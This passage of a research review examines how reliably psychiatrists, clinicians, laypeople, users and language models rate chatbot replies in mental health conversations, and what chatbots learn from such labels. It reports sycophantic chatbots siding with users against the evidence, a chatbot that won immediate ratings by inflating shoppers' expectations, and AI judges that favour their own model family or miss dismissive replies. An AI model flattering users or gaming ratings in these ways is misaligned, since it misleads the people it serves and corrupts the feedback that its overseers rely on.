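None of the intraclass correlation coefficients (ICCs) for a single rater reaches 0.40, the usual threshold for fair reliability. Averaging the three psychiatrists' ratings raises the ICCs to between 0.22 and 0.56. The psychiatrists agreed least on the boundaries factor, which covers how clearly a reply explains the limits of an AI and when to see a professional. The culture-minded psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2 on this factor. The safety-minded psychiatrist gave 170 replies a 4, and the culture-minded psychiatrist gave 163 of those a 2.

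The psychiatrists also seem to have made fewer than eight separate judgments. Scores for the severity and the likelihood of harm correlated 0.91. The engagement-minded psychiatrist's scores for empathy and boundaries correlated 0.90, as if a single overall impression had produced both. The same correlation was 0.40 for the safety-minded psychiatrist and 0.05 for the culture-minded one, but the culture-minded psychiatrist gave nearly every reply a 2 for boundaries, so those scores varied too little to correlate much with empathy.

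The three psychiatrists disagreed most about replies to users with hallucinations or suicidal thoughts. On both topics, their scores differed from the group's mean by an average of 0.60 points, compared with 0.46 for ADHD. Seven of the ten most disputed replies concerned suicide or self-harm. Jafari and colleagues call this a paradox because the stakes are highest there and the safety rules are clearer. But the 0.14-point gap from ADHD is small on a five-point scale. Replies about suicide may also have varied more in quality, giving raters more room to differ.

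The paper is inconsistent about the direction of the two harm scales. In the rubric, 5 means no foreseeable harm and 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. In the results section, the paper treats high scores as more harm and concludes that the culture-minded psychiatrist found the replies both the least adequate and the most dangerous. The raters almost certainly used the rubric's direction. The rubric's descriptions were on their screens as they scored, and the average harm scores of 3.9 to 4.8 would otherwise mean that they expected typical replies from leading chatbots to do serious damage.

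If so, the psychiatrist who was strictest about empathy and boundaries was the least worried about harm, and the safety-minded psychiatrist saw less harm than the engagement-minded one. The reliability figures stay the same, because all three used the same scale, but the priorities the psychiatrists described in interviews explain their scores less well than the paper suggests.

### Studies with higher agreement

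Clinicians agreed far more in a study of VERA-MH, an open-source test of how chatbots respond to users at risk of suicide. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, Bentley and colleagues (2026) had language models play ten invented users, whose suicide risk ranged from none to immediate, in 90 conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. The raters were six clinicians employed by Spring Health, the company behind the test. A psychologist and two counsellors or therapists rated each conversation independently.

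The clinicians filled in a 30-item form, with each item tied to a specific criterion. For example, they noted whether the chatbot asked clearly and directly about suicidal thoughts, and whether it gave the user a 24-hour crisis service. Their answers produced a rating on each of five dimensions: detecting risk, confirming it, guiding the user to human care, holding a supportive conversation and respecting the limits of an AI. The rating could be "best practice", "suboptimal but low potential for harm", "high potential for harm" or "not relevant". The worst behaviour on a dimension decided its rating.

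All three clinicians gave the same rating in 336 of 450 cases, and any two of them agreed 83% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.77 overall. Much of what they agreed on was easy to observe. For confirming risk, 144 of 270 ratings were "high potential for harm" because the chatbot never established whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe.

The remaining disagreements were often wide. In 63 of the 229 pairs of ratings that differed, one clinician chose "best practice" and another chose "high potential for harm". Such jumps are possible because a single item on the form can move a dimension from the best rating to the worst. Clinicians disagreed most on the dimension about guiding users to human care. Several of its items apply only if the user is in immediate danger, and clinicians have to judge whether that is the case. In 53 of 208 ratings of the simulated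 users, a clinician saw less suicide risk than the designers had written into the character.

Bentley and colleagues also had language models fill in the form. GPT-4o's ratings agreed with the clinicians' majority view at an alpha of 0.81, and three other models scored between 0.77 and 0.82. These figures aren't directly comparable with the clinicians' agreement with each other, because the majority view of three people contains less noise than one person's rating. Adding GPT-4o as a fourth rater gave an alpha of 0.76, almost the same as for the clinicians alone. The models also missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that most clinicians had rated "high potential for harm", the cases a safety test most needs to catch.

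Reese, Zeneli and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury*, found similar agreement about replies to users with psychosis. Three psychologists and two psychiatrists helped write seven yes-or-no questions, such as whether the reply validates the user's delusion and whether it fails to suggest professional help. Two raters with no clinical training answered all seven questions for 64 replies and reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.80. Raters may not need to be clinicians to agree when the questions are this specific, though clinicians might still answer them more accurately.

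Even yes-or-no questions vary in difficulty. Reese and colleagues compared the two raters' agreed answers with the majority vote of three language models. Kappa was 0.97 for whether the reply failed to refer the user to a professional, but 0.34 for whether it encouraged or embellished the delusion. A referral is usually worded plainly, but deciding whether a sympathetic sentence embellishes a delusion takes interpretation, as does deciding whether Reply A in the running example merely comforts the user or encourages them to give up on their friends.

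### Raw agreement and chance

OpenAI had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies to users in serious distress. It reports that they agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. This range is hard to compare with the 83% in the VERA-MH study because OpenAI does not correct for chance.

The correction depends on how common good replies are. Suppose two clinicians agree on 75% of replies, and each considers half of all replies desirable. They would agree on 50% by chance (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5), so kappa is

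(0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

If each considers 80% of the replies desirable, chance agreement rises to 68% (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), and kappa falls to

(0.75 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) = 0.22

OpenAI does not give the share of desirable replies in these reviews. It describes the agreement as fair and the conversations as challenging, so the share may have been well below 80% and kappa closer to 0.5. In the VERA-MH study, the clinicians spread their ratings over four categories, so chance agreement was only about 28%, and 83% raw agreement gives an alpha of 0.77.

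Clinicians who disagree on a quarter of replies can still make useful comparisons between models. OpenAI's clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 model than from GPT-4o. If they disagreed because of random errors, the true improvement was probably larger, since such errors add false "undesired" ratings to both models, making them look more alike. Two raters who each err at random on about 15% of replies would agree about 75% of the time. With that error rate, a fall in truly undesired replies from 40% to 10% would be measured as a fall from about 43% to 22%, so OpenAI could still tell which model was better but would underestimate the difference.

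### Why the figures differ

| Study | Raters | What they judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jafari and colleagues | Three psychiatrists | Eight qualities, each from 1 to 5 | ICC 0.09 to 0.30 |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Desirable or undesirable | 71% to 77%, not corrected for chance |
| Bentley and colleagues | Six clinicians from one company | 30 items that produce five ratings | Alpha 0.77 |
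| Reese and colleagues | Two people without clinical training | Seven yes-or-no questions | Kappa 0.80 |

Raters generally agree more about specific behaviours than about general qualities. Reese and colleagues report that Moore and colleagues used an even more specific method, writing a separate yes-or-no question for each user message. Moore and colleagues' two human raters reached a kappa of 0.96. But such questions take a lot of work to write and cannot be reused for a new message.

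Experts sometimes agree more about general qualities than they did in the study by Jafari and colleagues. In *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025), three experts reached a median reliability of 0.53 for empathy on one rating framework and 0.60 on a related item about feeling understood. The two studies used different statistics and different conversations, but these results suggest that experts can agree more about empathy than the ICC of 0.20 indicates.

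A rating format can separate disagreement about whether a behaviour is present from disagreement about how strong it is. Chi and colleagues first asked whether a behaviour was present, and only then how strong it was, from 1 to 4. Two raters may agree that a reply endorses the user's account but differ over how strongly. On an ordinary five-point scale, that looks the same as one of them missing the endorsement. The distinction is useful to developers because defining the levels better could help with disagreement about strength, while an overlooked behaviour calls for training or a different rater.

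Shared background probably contributed to the high agreement on VERA-MH. All six clinicians were team leads at the same company, and Bentley and colleagues acknowledge that common procedures and rules about risk may have inflated the agreement. The clinicians also trained together and received general feedback after every 30 conversations. The feedback cannot be the main reason they agreed, because alpha was already 0.81 for the first 30 conversations, before they had received any. Their shared training and employer could be the main reason, but only a study with outside clinicians would show how much these matter.

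Agreement as measured by the ICC also depends on how much the replies differ in quality. If differences between raters, together with noise, contribute a variance of 0.40, and the quality of the replies has a variance of 0.15, the ICC is 0.15/0.55, or 0.27. If adding some much worse replies raises the variance in quality to 0.60, the ICC rises to 0.60/1.00, or 0.60, even though the raters are the same and no more careful than before.

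This may well have lowered the ICCs in Jafari and colleagues' study. Most average scores were close to 4, and a typical pair of psychiatrists gave identical scores to about a third of the replies. The VERA-MH conversations varied more, from users with no suicidal thoughts to users in immediate danger, and the clinicians used every category often. Removing the ratings that followed automatically when the whole form was irrelevant made little difference to the clinicians' agreement, so these easy cases seem to explain little of it.

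The studies differ in all these ways at once, so it is impossible to tell how much each difference affects agreement. A fair test would give the same clinicians the same replies in both formats.

A form that produces better agreement also covers less. Raters using VERA-MH would probably mark every dimension "not relevant" for the user who has stopped seeing friends, unless they took the withdrawal as a sign of suicide risk. A developer could add an item on whether the reply mentions the user's friends. Raters would agree almost perfectly that Reply B does and Reply A does not, but they might still disagree about which reply is better.

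### Scores and preferences

Jafari and colleagues collected scores on eight factors and measured agreement with an ICC that counts differences in raters' strictness as disagreement. A preference label, however, usually comes from comparing two replies, so a rater's strictness cancels out.

Krippendorff's alpha is even more sensitive to differences in how strictly raters score. If one rater gave every reply a 4 and another gave every reply a 2, alpha would be about −1, although neither rater prefers any reply to any other. A large constant gap between the psychiatrists' scores is enough to produce the alpha of −0.203 for boundaries, which Jafari and colleagues interpret as a sign that some raters scored low whenever others scored high.

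Their published figures allow a rough estimate of what remains for boundaries once the constant gaps are gone. The average scores of the three psychiatrists (3.82, 3.54 and 2.13) have a variance of 0.82. The variance within a psychiatrist's own scores is about 0.41 on average, assuming that the engagement-minded psychiatrist's scores varied about as much as the safety-minded one's. Ignoring the constant gaps therefore multiplies the ICC by

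(0.82 + 0.41) / 0.41 = 3

which takes it from 0.087 to about 0.26. So most of the apparent disagreement about boundaries was strictness, but agreement would still be poor without it. The culture-minded psychiatrist would also have little to contribute to a comparison. Someone who gives 92% of replies a 2 will score two randomly chosen replies the same about 85% of the time.

Asking raters to compare two replies to the same message can also lower agreement. Raters may agree that chatbots generally respond worse to delusions than to ADHD, which raises the ICC across all 360 replies. That shared view doesn't help them choose between two replies to the same message, which may be much closer in quality.

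All three psychiatrists scored four replies to each of 90 messages, which gives 540 pairs of replies to the same message. One could use the individual scores to work out which reply in each pair each psychiatrist rated higher, then count how often they agreed. Jafari and colleagues do not report this analysis. It would only approximate how often the psychiatrists would agree when comparing replies directly, because people who see two replies side by side may notice differences that they miss when scoring them one at a time.

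*Mind Companion* (2026), a study of a therapy chatbot, suggests that a rater's strictness can affect scores a lot but rankings little. Eleven mental health professionals gave replies by GPT-5.2 an average of 5.30 for overall quality. A language model gave them 6.65, but it ranked the systems in the same order as the professionals did. If a developer relied on these scores, the choice of rater could affect whether they judged GPT-5.2 good enough to release, but not which system they chose.

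### Whether the disagreement can be resolved

Jafari and colleagues doubt that more training or discussion would make their psychiatrists agree. The engagement-minded psychiatrist said, "There's no blood test for a good response," and the researchers likewise argue that discussion can only find a correct answer if there is one. They also argue that agreement was poor even after careful calibration, and that the interviews revealed coherent philosophies behind the scores.

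The calibration was fairly short for eight scales with five levels each. The experts in the Swedish study of cognitive behavioural therapy trained for eight hours, and the two clinicians who scored Anderson's film test practised for two days. Jafari and colleagues reply that longer training could lead experts to suppress their own judgment to match the group. A developer would want raters to conform to an agreed professional standard if the labels are meant to show whether replies meet it. But if the labels are meant to predict what will help the user, raters who have learned to agree may share the same mistake.

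The interviews are weaker evidence than they seem because the psychiatrists gave them after finishing the ratings and may have been finding reasons for scores they had given on impulse. Only one psychiatrist represented each outlook, so the effect of a clinical philosophy can't be separated from one person's habits. Nobody rated the same reply twice, so some of the disagreement could come from inconsistency in each psychiatrist's own scoring. The 332 scores of 2 are too regular to be noise, but they also come from one person. Without that psychiatrist, the largest gap in average scores for boundaries falls from 1.69 points to 0.28.

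The wording of the boundaries scale probably increased the disagreement. Level 2 is for replies that have no disclaimer and overstep into diagnosis or treatment plans. Level 4 is for replies that clearly state their role and recommend professional care when warranted. A reply that recommends a doctor, diagnoses nothing and never mentions being an AI fits neither description. The culture-minded psychiatrist apparently chose 2 because the disclaimer was missing, while the safety-minded psychiatrist thought that suggesting professional help was enough. If the rubric had used separate items for stating that the reply is from an AI and for recommending professional help, the two psychiatrists would presumably have agreed on nearly every reply.

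Clinicians would disagree about whether a chatbot should have to say that it is an AI. VERA-MH's rubric counts a failure to tell or remind the user as suboptimal but unlikely to cause harm. The clinicians who used the rubric did not need to agree with this rule to apply it, because VERA-MH had already settled it after consulting outside clinicians, researchers, developers and people with lived experience.

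Two rubrics can therefore both be reliable and still favour opposite replies. OpenAI has published an example of how it wants ChatGPT to respond to a user who believes that aircraft are stealing their thoughts. ChatGPT says that no outside force can do this, offers a calming exercise, suggests talking to a professional or a friend, and asks what feels most frightening. Under the criteria of Reese and colleagues, the reply passes on referral but fails on at least three other points, because it challenges the delusion, gives advice beyond the referral and encourages the user to keep talking. Clinicians helped with both standards. Reese and colleagues themselves mention that guidelines for treating psychosis encourage patients to re-evaluate such beliefs, although a chatbot may be a worse place to try this than a clinic.

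Some of these disputes are about facts. A trial could test whether reminding users that the chatbot is an AI makes them rely on it less or just makes them leave, and whether challenging a delusion makes it stronger. The psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues had no such evidence, so they relied on their clinical experience, which differed. Other disputes would remain after any trial. If reminders prevented some users from becoming dependent but drove away others who had nobody else to talk to, clinicians could accept the same figures and still weigh the two groups differently.

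Psychiatrists also disagree about patients they have met. Jafari and colleagues cite field trials of the DSM-5, the main American manual of psychiatric diagnoses, in which kappa ranged from 0.20 to 0.78 depending on the diagnosis. A rater who sees one message has far less information and must imagine who sent it. The engagement-minded psychiatrist pointed out that two raters might imagine different people. Giving all raters the same short description of the user would be an easy way to find out how much of their disagreement comes from imagining different users.

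### Adding more raters

If the disagreement were mostly noise, a larger panel would make the average score reliable. By the Spearman–Brown formula, 11 psychiatrists like these would have to score every reply for the average to reach a reliability of 0.8. Scores for boundaries alone, which had an ICC of 0.087, would require 42 psychiatrists.

In Stanford HAI's *Stanford Study Exposes Major Flaw in AI Mental Health Safety Testing* (2026), Jafari argues that even a thousand experts would not help, and that averaging experts who disagree steers a model "toward no one's ideal at all." The article also reports that when the researchers polled more than 100 psychiatrists at a conference, their answers on safety, empathy and correctness were almost evenly split. This informal poll is weak evidence about typical AI replies, since speakers have good reason to show an audience the most controversial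 ones.

An average can be useful even if it matches nobody's opinion. If several clinicians estimate how many users will close the chat after a cold reply, the average may match none of their estimates and still be closer to the truth than most of them. More raters help in such cases, as long as they don't all make the same mistake. The mismatch is a much stronger objection to averaging when raters want different things. The average of "always remind the user" and "never remind the user" could be a chatbot that gives a half-hearted reminder, which neither side asked for.

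Preference labels usually lead to a different result, because they record which reply won, not how much the raters disagreed. Suppose two thirds of psychiatrists prefer a reply without the reminder and one third prefer the same reply with it. Training magnifies the gap, so the chatbot could end up leaving the reminder out almost every time. Recruiting a thousand psychiatrists would measure the split more precisely, but could not show that the majority was right.

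Jafari and colleagues prefer to keep the disagreement in the data. They suggest that experts state their clinical outlook before they start labelling, so that developers can model each outlook separately and give more weight to the one that suits the product. This could work for a crisis line, whose users are mostly in similar situations. But developers of a general chatbot can't know whether the next user will be idly curious or in danger, as Jafari and colleagues acknowledge, so someone would still have to choose a default outlook.

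They also propose that strong disagreement among experts should trigger human review or more conservative behaviour by the chatbot. Human review is sensible, at least where someone is available to do it. Conservative behaviour is harder to define, because the psychiatrists disagreed about that too. A cautious reply that recommends professional help and says little else might satisfy the safety-minded psychiatrist, but the engagement-minded one would worry that it would make the user leave the chat.

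## How users, laypeople and language models compare with clinicians as raters

Clinicians often disagree with one another, so a developer might ask whether cheaper or more numerous raters would do just as well. The answer depends partly on what each group can know. Users know their own situation and clinicians know patterns of risk, but laypeople reading the chat have neither advantage and must imagine themselves in the user's place. A language model can draw on a vast amount of writing about loneliness and depression, but it also sees only the chat, and it may favor the kinds of replies the chatbot tends to give.

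### Clinicians and language models

In *CounselBench* (2025), Li, Yao and colleagues had clinicians and language models rate the same 400 answers. They took 100 questions on topics from grief to eating disorders from CounselChat, a public forum where therapists reply to anonymous posts. GPT-4, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro each answered every question, and the fourth answer was the therapist reply with the most forum votes. A hundred American mental health professionals rated the answers, with five rating each one. They saw the four answers to a question side by side in random order and did not know that an AI had written any of them.

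| Answers by | Overall quality (1 to 5) | Empathy (1 to 5) | Toxicity (1 to 5, lower is better) | Flagged as giving medical advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 | 4.29 | 4.22 | 1.36 | 14% |
| GPT-4 | 3.28 | 3.37 | 1.78 | 7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 3.26 | 2.76 | 1.64 | 8% |
| Therapists | 2.60 | 2.72 | 2.56 | 17% |

The professionals agreed with each other far more than the three psychiatrists in the study by Jafari and colleagues, with a Krippendorff's alpha between 0.72 and 0.83 on each of the five scales. Li and colleagues calculated alpha separately for each question and then averaged the results, so the figures measure agreement about competing answers to the same question, which is close to what a preference label requires. Agreement was presumably higher because the four answers often differed a lot in quality.

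The language models rated the same answers by the same criteria and were mostly more generous than the professionals. Many gave the AI-written answers perfect or nearly perfect marks for factual consistency. All gave every source the lowest possible toxicity score, even where professionals had flagged something harmful or dismissive. When asked to copy out any problematic sentences, most models found none of those that at least two professionals had flagged as toxic or factually wrong, and some found a few of those flagged for medical advice.

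Generous scoring alone would not matter much for preference labels, but a judge that gives every reply the same toxicity score cannot help a developer choose between a kind reply and a dismissive one.

Li and colleagues also report that the models ranked the answers differently from the professionals, but this finding is less convincing. Their main example is that the models preferred Gemini's answers to GPT-4's, but the professionals' scores for the two differed by only 0.02 points. GPT-5's preferences came closest to the professionals', so newer models may be better judges.

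Some of the models' misses depend on how medical advice is defined. The professionals counted suggestions of mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy as medical advice, because they thought such techniques need tailoring to the person. By this definition, the therapists on the forum gave medical advice most often. A model that didn't flag these suggestions may have been applying a looser definition, which clearer instructions could correct. Li and colleagues later gave GPT-4.1 a narrower task, deciding whether a reply contained one specific failure, such as naming a medication. A professional who checked 96 of its decisions agreed with 73% of them. The language models that filled in the detailed VERA-MH form matched clinicians fairly well, though they too missed some of the worst cases.

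Language models are attractive as raters because they are cheap and consistent, but consistency can mislead. In *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (2025), Dsouza and Kovatchev compared labels from 33 computer science students with labels from several language models, for 720 pairs of general chatbot replies. The models tended to agree with each other more than the students did, which Dsouza and Kovatchev see as a possible sign of shared bias. Shared errors undo much of the benefit of a panel. If the errors of k judges all correlate ρ with each other, averaging the judges reduces error only as much as averaging

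k / (1 + (k − 1)·ρ)

independent ones. With nine models and a correlation of 0.8, that is 1.2 judges.

The students also rated each reply on its own and, at another time, chose between the two. Their scores and choices agreed in only 60% of cases, though they pointed to opposite replies in just 12%. Most studies that compare groups of raters collect scores, so their results may not carry over exactly to preferences.

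A model used as a judge may also favour replies from its own family. In *PSYCHOSAFE*, Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues (2026) compared three models as judges of a chatbot's refusals of dangerous requests, and chose the one that agreed best with two human raters. One rater was a doctoral student in psychology and the other studied business informatics. The chosen judge had kappas of 0.57 and 0.61 with them, and came from the same Qwen family as the chatbot. Favouritism would have done little harm here, because every refusal came from a Qwen model and would have benefited equally. It would be a greater concern if a developer used the judge to compare a Qwen chatbot with a competitor's.

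### Experts and crowdworkers

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* compares language models with experts and crowdworkers, who do small online tasks for pay. All three groups scored 200 text conversations in which one person describes a problem and another tries to help, rating up to nine features of each conversation depending on which of four rating frameworks applied. The experts' field was communication, so the study is only indirect evidence about clinicians.

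The table measures agreement with weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The first column gives the median kappa across the three pairs of experts. The other columns show how well the scores from Gemini 2.5 Pro and the crowdworkers agree with the middle score of the three experts.

| What they scored | Experts with each other | Language model with experts | Crowdworkers with experts |
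|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging the person to say more | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Emotional support | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| Making the person feel understood | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.20 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Expressing warmth or concern | 0.53 | 0.64 | 0.70 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Median of all 21 features | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.33 |

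As with VERA-MH, comparison with a pooled score favours the model, so its median of 0.60 does not show that it rates better than an expert. But it scored well above the crowdworkers, who were also compared with the pooled score. The model did worst at identifying replies that dismiss emotions, a problem similar to the one the CounselBench judges missed. Two studies with different models and different experts therefore suggest that language models are better at identifying supportive behaviour than at detecting dismissive replies.

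Crowdworkers gave higher average scores than the experts on 18 of the 21 features, and sometimes reached the opposite judgment. In one conversation, the supporter answered a complaint by saying that everyone wishes things were different. The experts called this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as everybody's. One of four crowdworkers agreed, but the others thought it validated the person's emotions, encouraged them to say more or showed understanding. In 48% of the conversations that experts found dismissive, at least one crowdworker saw validation or understanding, whereas the experts never disagreed with each other in this way.

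In another example, a supporter asked a lonely person whether there was anyone in their life they could reach out to. A crowdworker gave this question the top score for exploring the person's situation. All three experts gave it a weak score because they found it superficial and thought it left the work of support to the person who needed it. Reply B asks a more specific question, about a friend the user misses, but some experts might object to it for the same reason.

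In one of the four datasets, the people who had asked for support had also rated how the reply made them feel. On six of the nine features there, the crowdworkers' scores were closer to theirs than the experts' were, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. Laypeople may be better than experts at guessing how a reply feels. But perhaps both groups simply gave high marks. If two sets of ratings are equally spread out, weighted kappa is

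2r / (2 + d²)

where r is their correlation and d is the gap between their averages, in standard deviations. With a correlation of 0.33 and no gap, kappa is 0.33. If the experts were stricter by one standard deviation, it would fall to 0.22 even though they ordered the replies just as well, and it would take a gap of two standard deviations to bring it down to 0.11. Strictness could thus explain a good part of the difference, and it would matter little for preference labels. Neither group came close to matching the recipients, which is a good reason to ask users themselves how a reply felt.

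### Laypeople's preference for AI replies

Laypeople often rate AI replies at least as highly as those of trained helpers. In *When ELIZA meets therapists* (2025), Hatch, Goodman and colleagues showed 830 Americans replies to 18 short scenes from couple therapy. For each scene, participants saw either ChatGPT's reply or a professional's, chosen at random, and weren't told which it was. The 13 professionals, most of them psychologists, knew they were competing with ChatGPT. They voted on which of their replies to enter, and the research team voted on which of ChatGPT's to enter.

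Participants rated each reply on five qualities, such as whether it was caring and whether a good therapist would say it. On a total scale from 5 to 35, ChatGPT averaged 27.72 and the therapists 26.12. Hatch and colleagues call this a large difference and report a standardised effect size of 1.63, but that is almost the same as the raw gap of 1.60 points. The gap is small, at about a third of a point on each seven-point question.

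Participants could hardly tell who had written each reply, correctly identifying therapists' replies 56% of the time and ChatGPT's 51% of the time. But replies they attributed to a therapist scored 5.7 points higher than those they attributed to ChatGPT, more than three times the gap between replies actually written by therapists and those written by ChatGPT. Participants may have marked down replies they suspected came from an AI, or they may have assumed that a reply they liked came from a therapist.

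*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) tested whether knowing the source of a reply changes people's preferences. In its third experiment, 247 people read ten short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by ChatGPT and one by a trained crisis-line volunteer. Participants were randomly assigned to be told or not told which reply was which. Those who were not told preferred the AI's reply 74% of the time, and those who were told preferred it 62% of the time. Knowing the source therefore made people less likely to prefer the AI's reply, but they still chose it more often than the volunteer's.

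The professionals in CounselBench also rated all three AI models above the therapists, so AI's higher ratings cannot be due only to laypeople being fooled by fluent writing. Both groups may take length as a sign of care. ChatGPT's replies in the couple therapy study were nearly twice as long as the therapists'. When Hatch and colleagues used software to score the replies for empathy, ChatGPT led by 0.75 standard deviations, but by only 0.25 after they adjusted for length and types of words. With 36 replies, both estimates are very uncertain. If length does sway both groups, replacing laypeople with clinicians would not stop a chatbot from learning to write too much.

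Laypeople may also miss what training adds. In a supplementary comparison by Ovsyannikova and colleagues, raters judged ordinary people selected for their empathic writing to be no less compassionate than the crisis volunteers. Perhaps crisis training makes little difference to a short written reply to a stranger. Or it may teach volunteers to notice danger, a skill they can't show when responding to an everyday setback.

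### People with lived experience

People who have lived through a mental health condition know more about how a reply might feel than people who haven't. Someone who once stopped seeing friends might recognise "You're just easier to talk to" as an excuse they used to make. But they know their own experience best, and it may not be typical. If they recovered because an old friend kept reaching out, they could overrate replies that ask about friends, even when a user's friends are part of the problem.

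Most comparisons of raters do not identify people with lived experience, although some of the laypeople probably have it. In Hatch and colleagues' couple therapy study, about 18% of the panel, or some 150 people, had been in couple therapy. The data are public, so anyone could check whether these former clients preferred different replies from everyone else. A fuller test would give the same conversations to clinicians, current users and people with lived experience, and ask each group separately how a reply would feel and what risks it misses. People with lived experience might agree with users about how a reply would feel and with clinicians about the risks, which would make them especially useful where those two groups conflict.

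### Replies that take the user's side

Users have a stake that other raters lack because they judge replies about themselves. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects their ratings in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. A sycophantic chatbot flatters users or agrees with them too readily. Across 11 leading models, the chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the forum had decided that they were, the chatbots still sided with them 51% of the time.

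In the experiment closest to ordinary use, 800 people were randomly assigned to one of two versions of GPT-4o. They recalled a real conflict from their lives and discussed it with the model over eight rounds of messages. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), one version was instructed to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other to treat them as the opposite.

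People who talked to the sycophantic version ended up about one point more convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been right, and half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. Yet they rated its replies about half a point higher in quality, trusted it more and were more inclined to use it again. In experiments with invented conflicts, participants also wrote a letter to the other person. Half of those who had read a sycophantic reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had read a critical one.

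A half-point difference in quality ratings is enough to affect training. The confidence interval that Cheng and colleagues report implies a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. At that spread, a randomly chosen user of the sycophantic version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen user of the critical version about 59% of the time. If direct comparisons split the same way, the reward gap would be about 0.36. Training would then multiply the odds of the sycophantic reply by about 38, according to the formula for the optimal chatbot with τ = 0.1. In 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to ChatGPT because it flattered users too much.

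Asking users to mark down flattery might not help much, because they do not seem to recognise it. Participants described the sycophantic version as objective or fair about as often as the critical one. In another experiment, all the replies were written by AI, but participants who thought a person had written them rated them about 0.6 points higher. The replies did not influence these participants' view of the conflict any more strongly, so a rating can evidently rise without any change in the reply's effect on the reader.

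It is less certain that sycophancy left people worse off. In the invented conflicts, outside readers had judged the person to be in the wrong, so fewer apologies can reasonably count as a harm. In the live chats, nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have been right not to apologise. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions within minutes of the chat and did not follow up on the relationships.

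The study also had no neutral chatbot, because participants often took neutral replies as approval. It compared the sycophantic chatbot with one instructed to find the user's conduct unacceptable, and a half-point lead over such a chatbot is modest. Users might well accept disagreement from a chatbot that put it kindly. The experiments show that users favor replies that side with them, but not that they would choose Reply A over the gentler challenge in Reply B.

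The outside readers knew less about the conflict than the person who described it, but they had nothing to gain from a flattering verdict. A developer could therefore use raters with no stake in the conflict to check whether a reply sides with the user too readily, even if those raters are poor at guessing how the reply felt to the user.

### Ratings given at once and ratings given later

Therapy clients' ratings of their therapists' empathy and of the alliance weakly track improvement, which suggests that clients don't simply reward whatever flatters them. The ratings may track improvement partly because clients often give them after several sessions, when they have had some chance to see whether the therapist's suggestions work. Chatbot users, by contrast, typically rate a reply seconds after reading it.

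Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested how much this matters in shopping, a setting far from emotional support. They asked 200 people to shop for a product that met a given requirement, such as a television with a certain resolution. The shoppers had to ask a chatbot for the product details, then decided whether to buy and rated the chatbot from 1 to 5. Those who bought something then learned whether it met the requirement, and everyone rated the chatbot again.

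Half the shoppers used a chatbot trained on feedback given before the outcome was known, and the other half used one trained on feedback given afterward. Another language model, playing the customer, gave both kinds of feedback.

| Chatbot trained on | First rating | Rating after the outcome | Regret rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | 64% |
| Feedback after the outcome | 3.69 | 3.71 | 23% |

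The two chatbots received nearly equal immediate ratings, although one was much worse. Liang and colleagues' explanation is that a shopper who has not yet seen the product can only rate how well they expect things to go, and the chatbot has just shaped that expectation. If a reply has a real value v and raises the user's expectations by b more than the facts justify, the immediate rating reflects v + b, whereas a later rating is closer to v. The worse chatbot led by 0.05 points at first and trailed by 1.06 points later, so inflated expectations raised its immediate rating by about 1.1 points relative to the other's.

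Shoppers' immediate ratings correlated with how good their decisions actually were when they used the chatbot trained on later feedback, but there was no detectable correlation for the chatbot trained on immediate ratings. This may be another reason why clients' ratings of therapists carry some information. Therapists may want their clients to like them, but they haven't been adjusted thousands of times to earn high ratings. A question that measures therapists reasonably well can therefore be a poor measure of a chatbot that has already been trained on the answers.

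A chatbot for emotional support could also ask for a second rating, say two weeks after the conversation about friends. By then the user would know whether they had called anyone and how it went. But this feedback would rarely be as clear as it was for the shoppers, who learned a plain fact about a product.

Users may never discover some of a chatbot's mistakes. Suppose a chatbot persuades a user that a quarrel was entirely a friend's fault, so the user doesn't apologise and the friend stops calling. Two weeks later, the user may take the silence as proof that the chatbot was right and rate it higher than before.

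## What models learn from different sources of labels

The shopping experiment trained chatbots on two kinds of feedback and then tested which chatbot served people better. Most training experiments in emotional support instead train a chatbot on one source of labels and test whether its new replies score higher with similar raters. These experiments still show what a chatbot learns from its labels, which is not always what the developer intended.

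### A dataset labelled by GPT-4o

Zhang, Eack and Chen (2025), in *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills*, describe PsyCoPref, a dataset of about 36,000 preference pairs. They began with 26,483 client messages from public counselling datasets. For each message, they randomly chose four language models from a pool of 20 and told each to answer as a psychotherapist.

GPT-4o then scored every reply from 1 to 5 on seven principles, which the researchers had written with experts in social work and psychiatry. Four are basic requirements: empathy, relevance, clarity and avoiding harm. The other three, which come from counselling theory, are that the reply helps clients explore their own thoughts, supports their confidence in making decisions, and suits their readiness to change. Each reply's overall score was the average of its seven scores.

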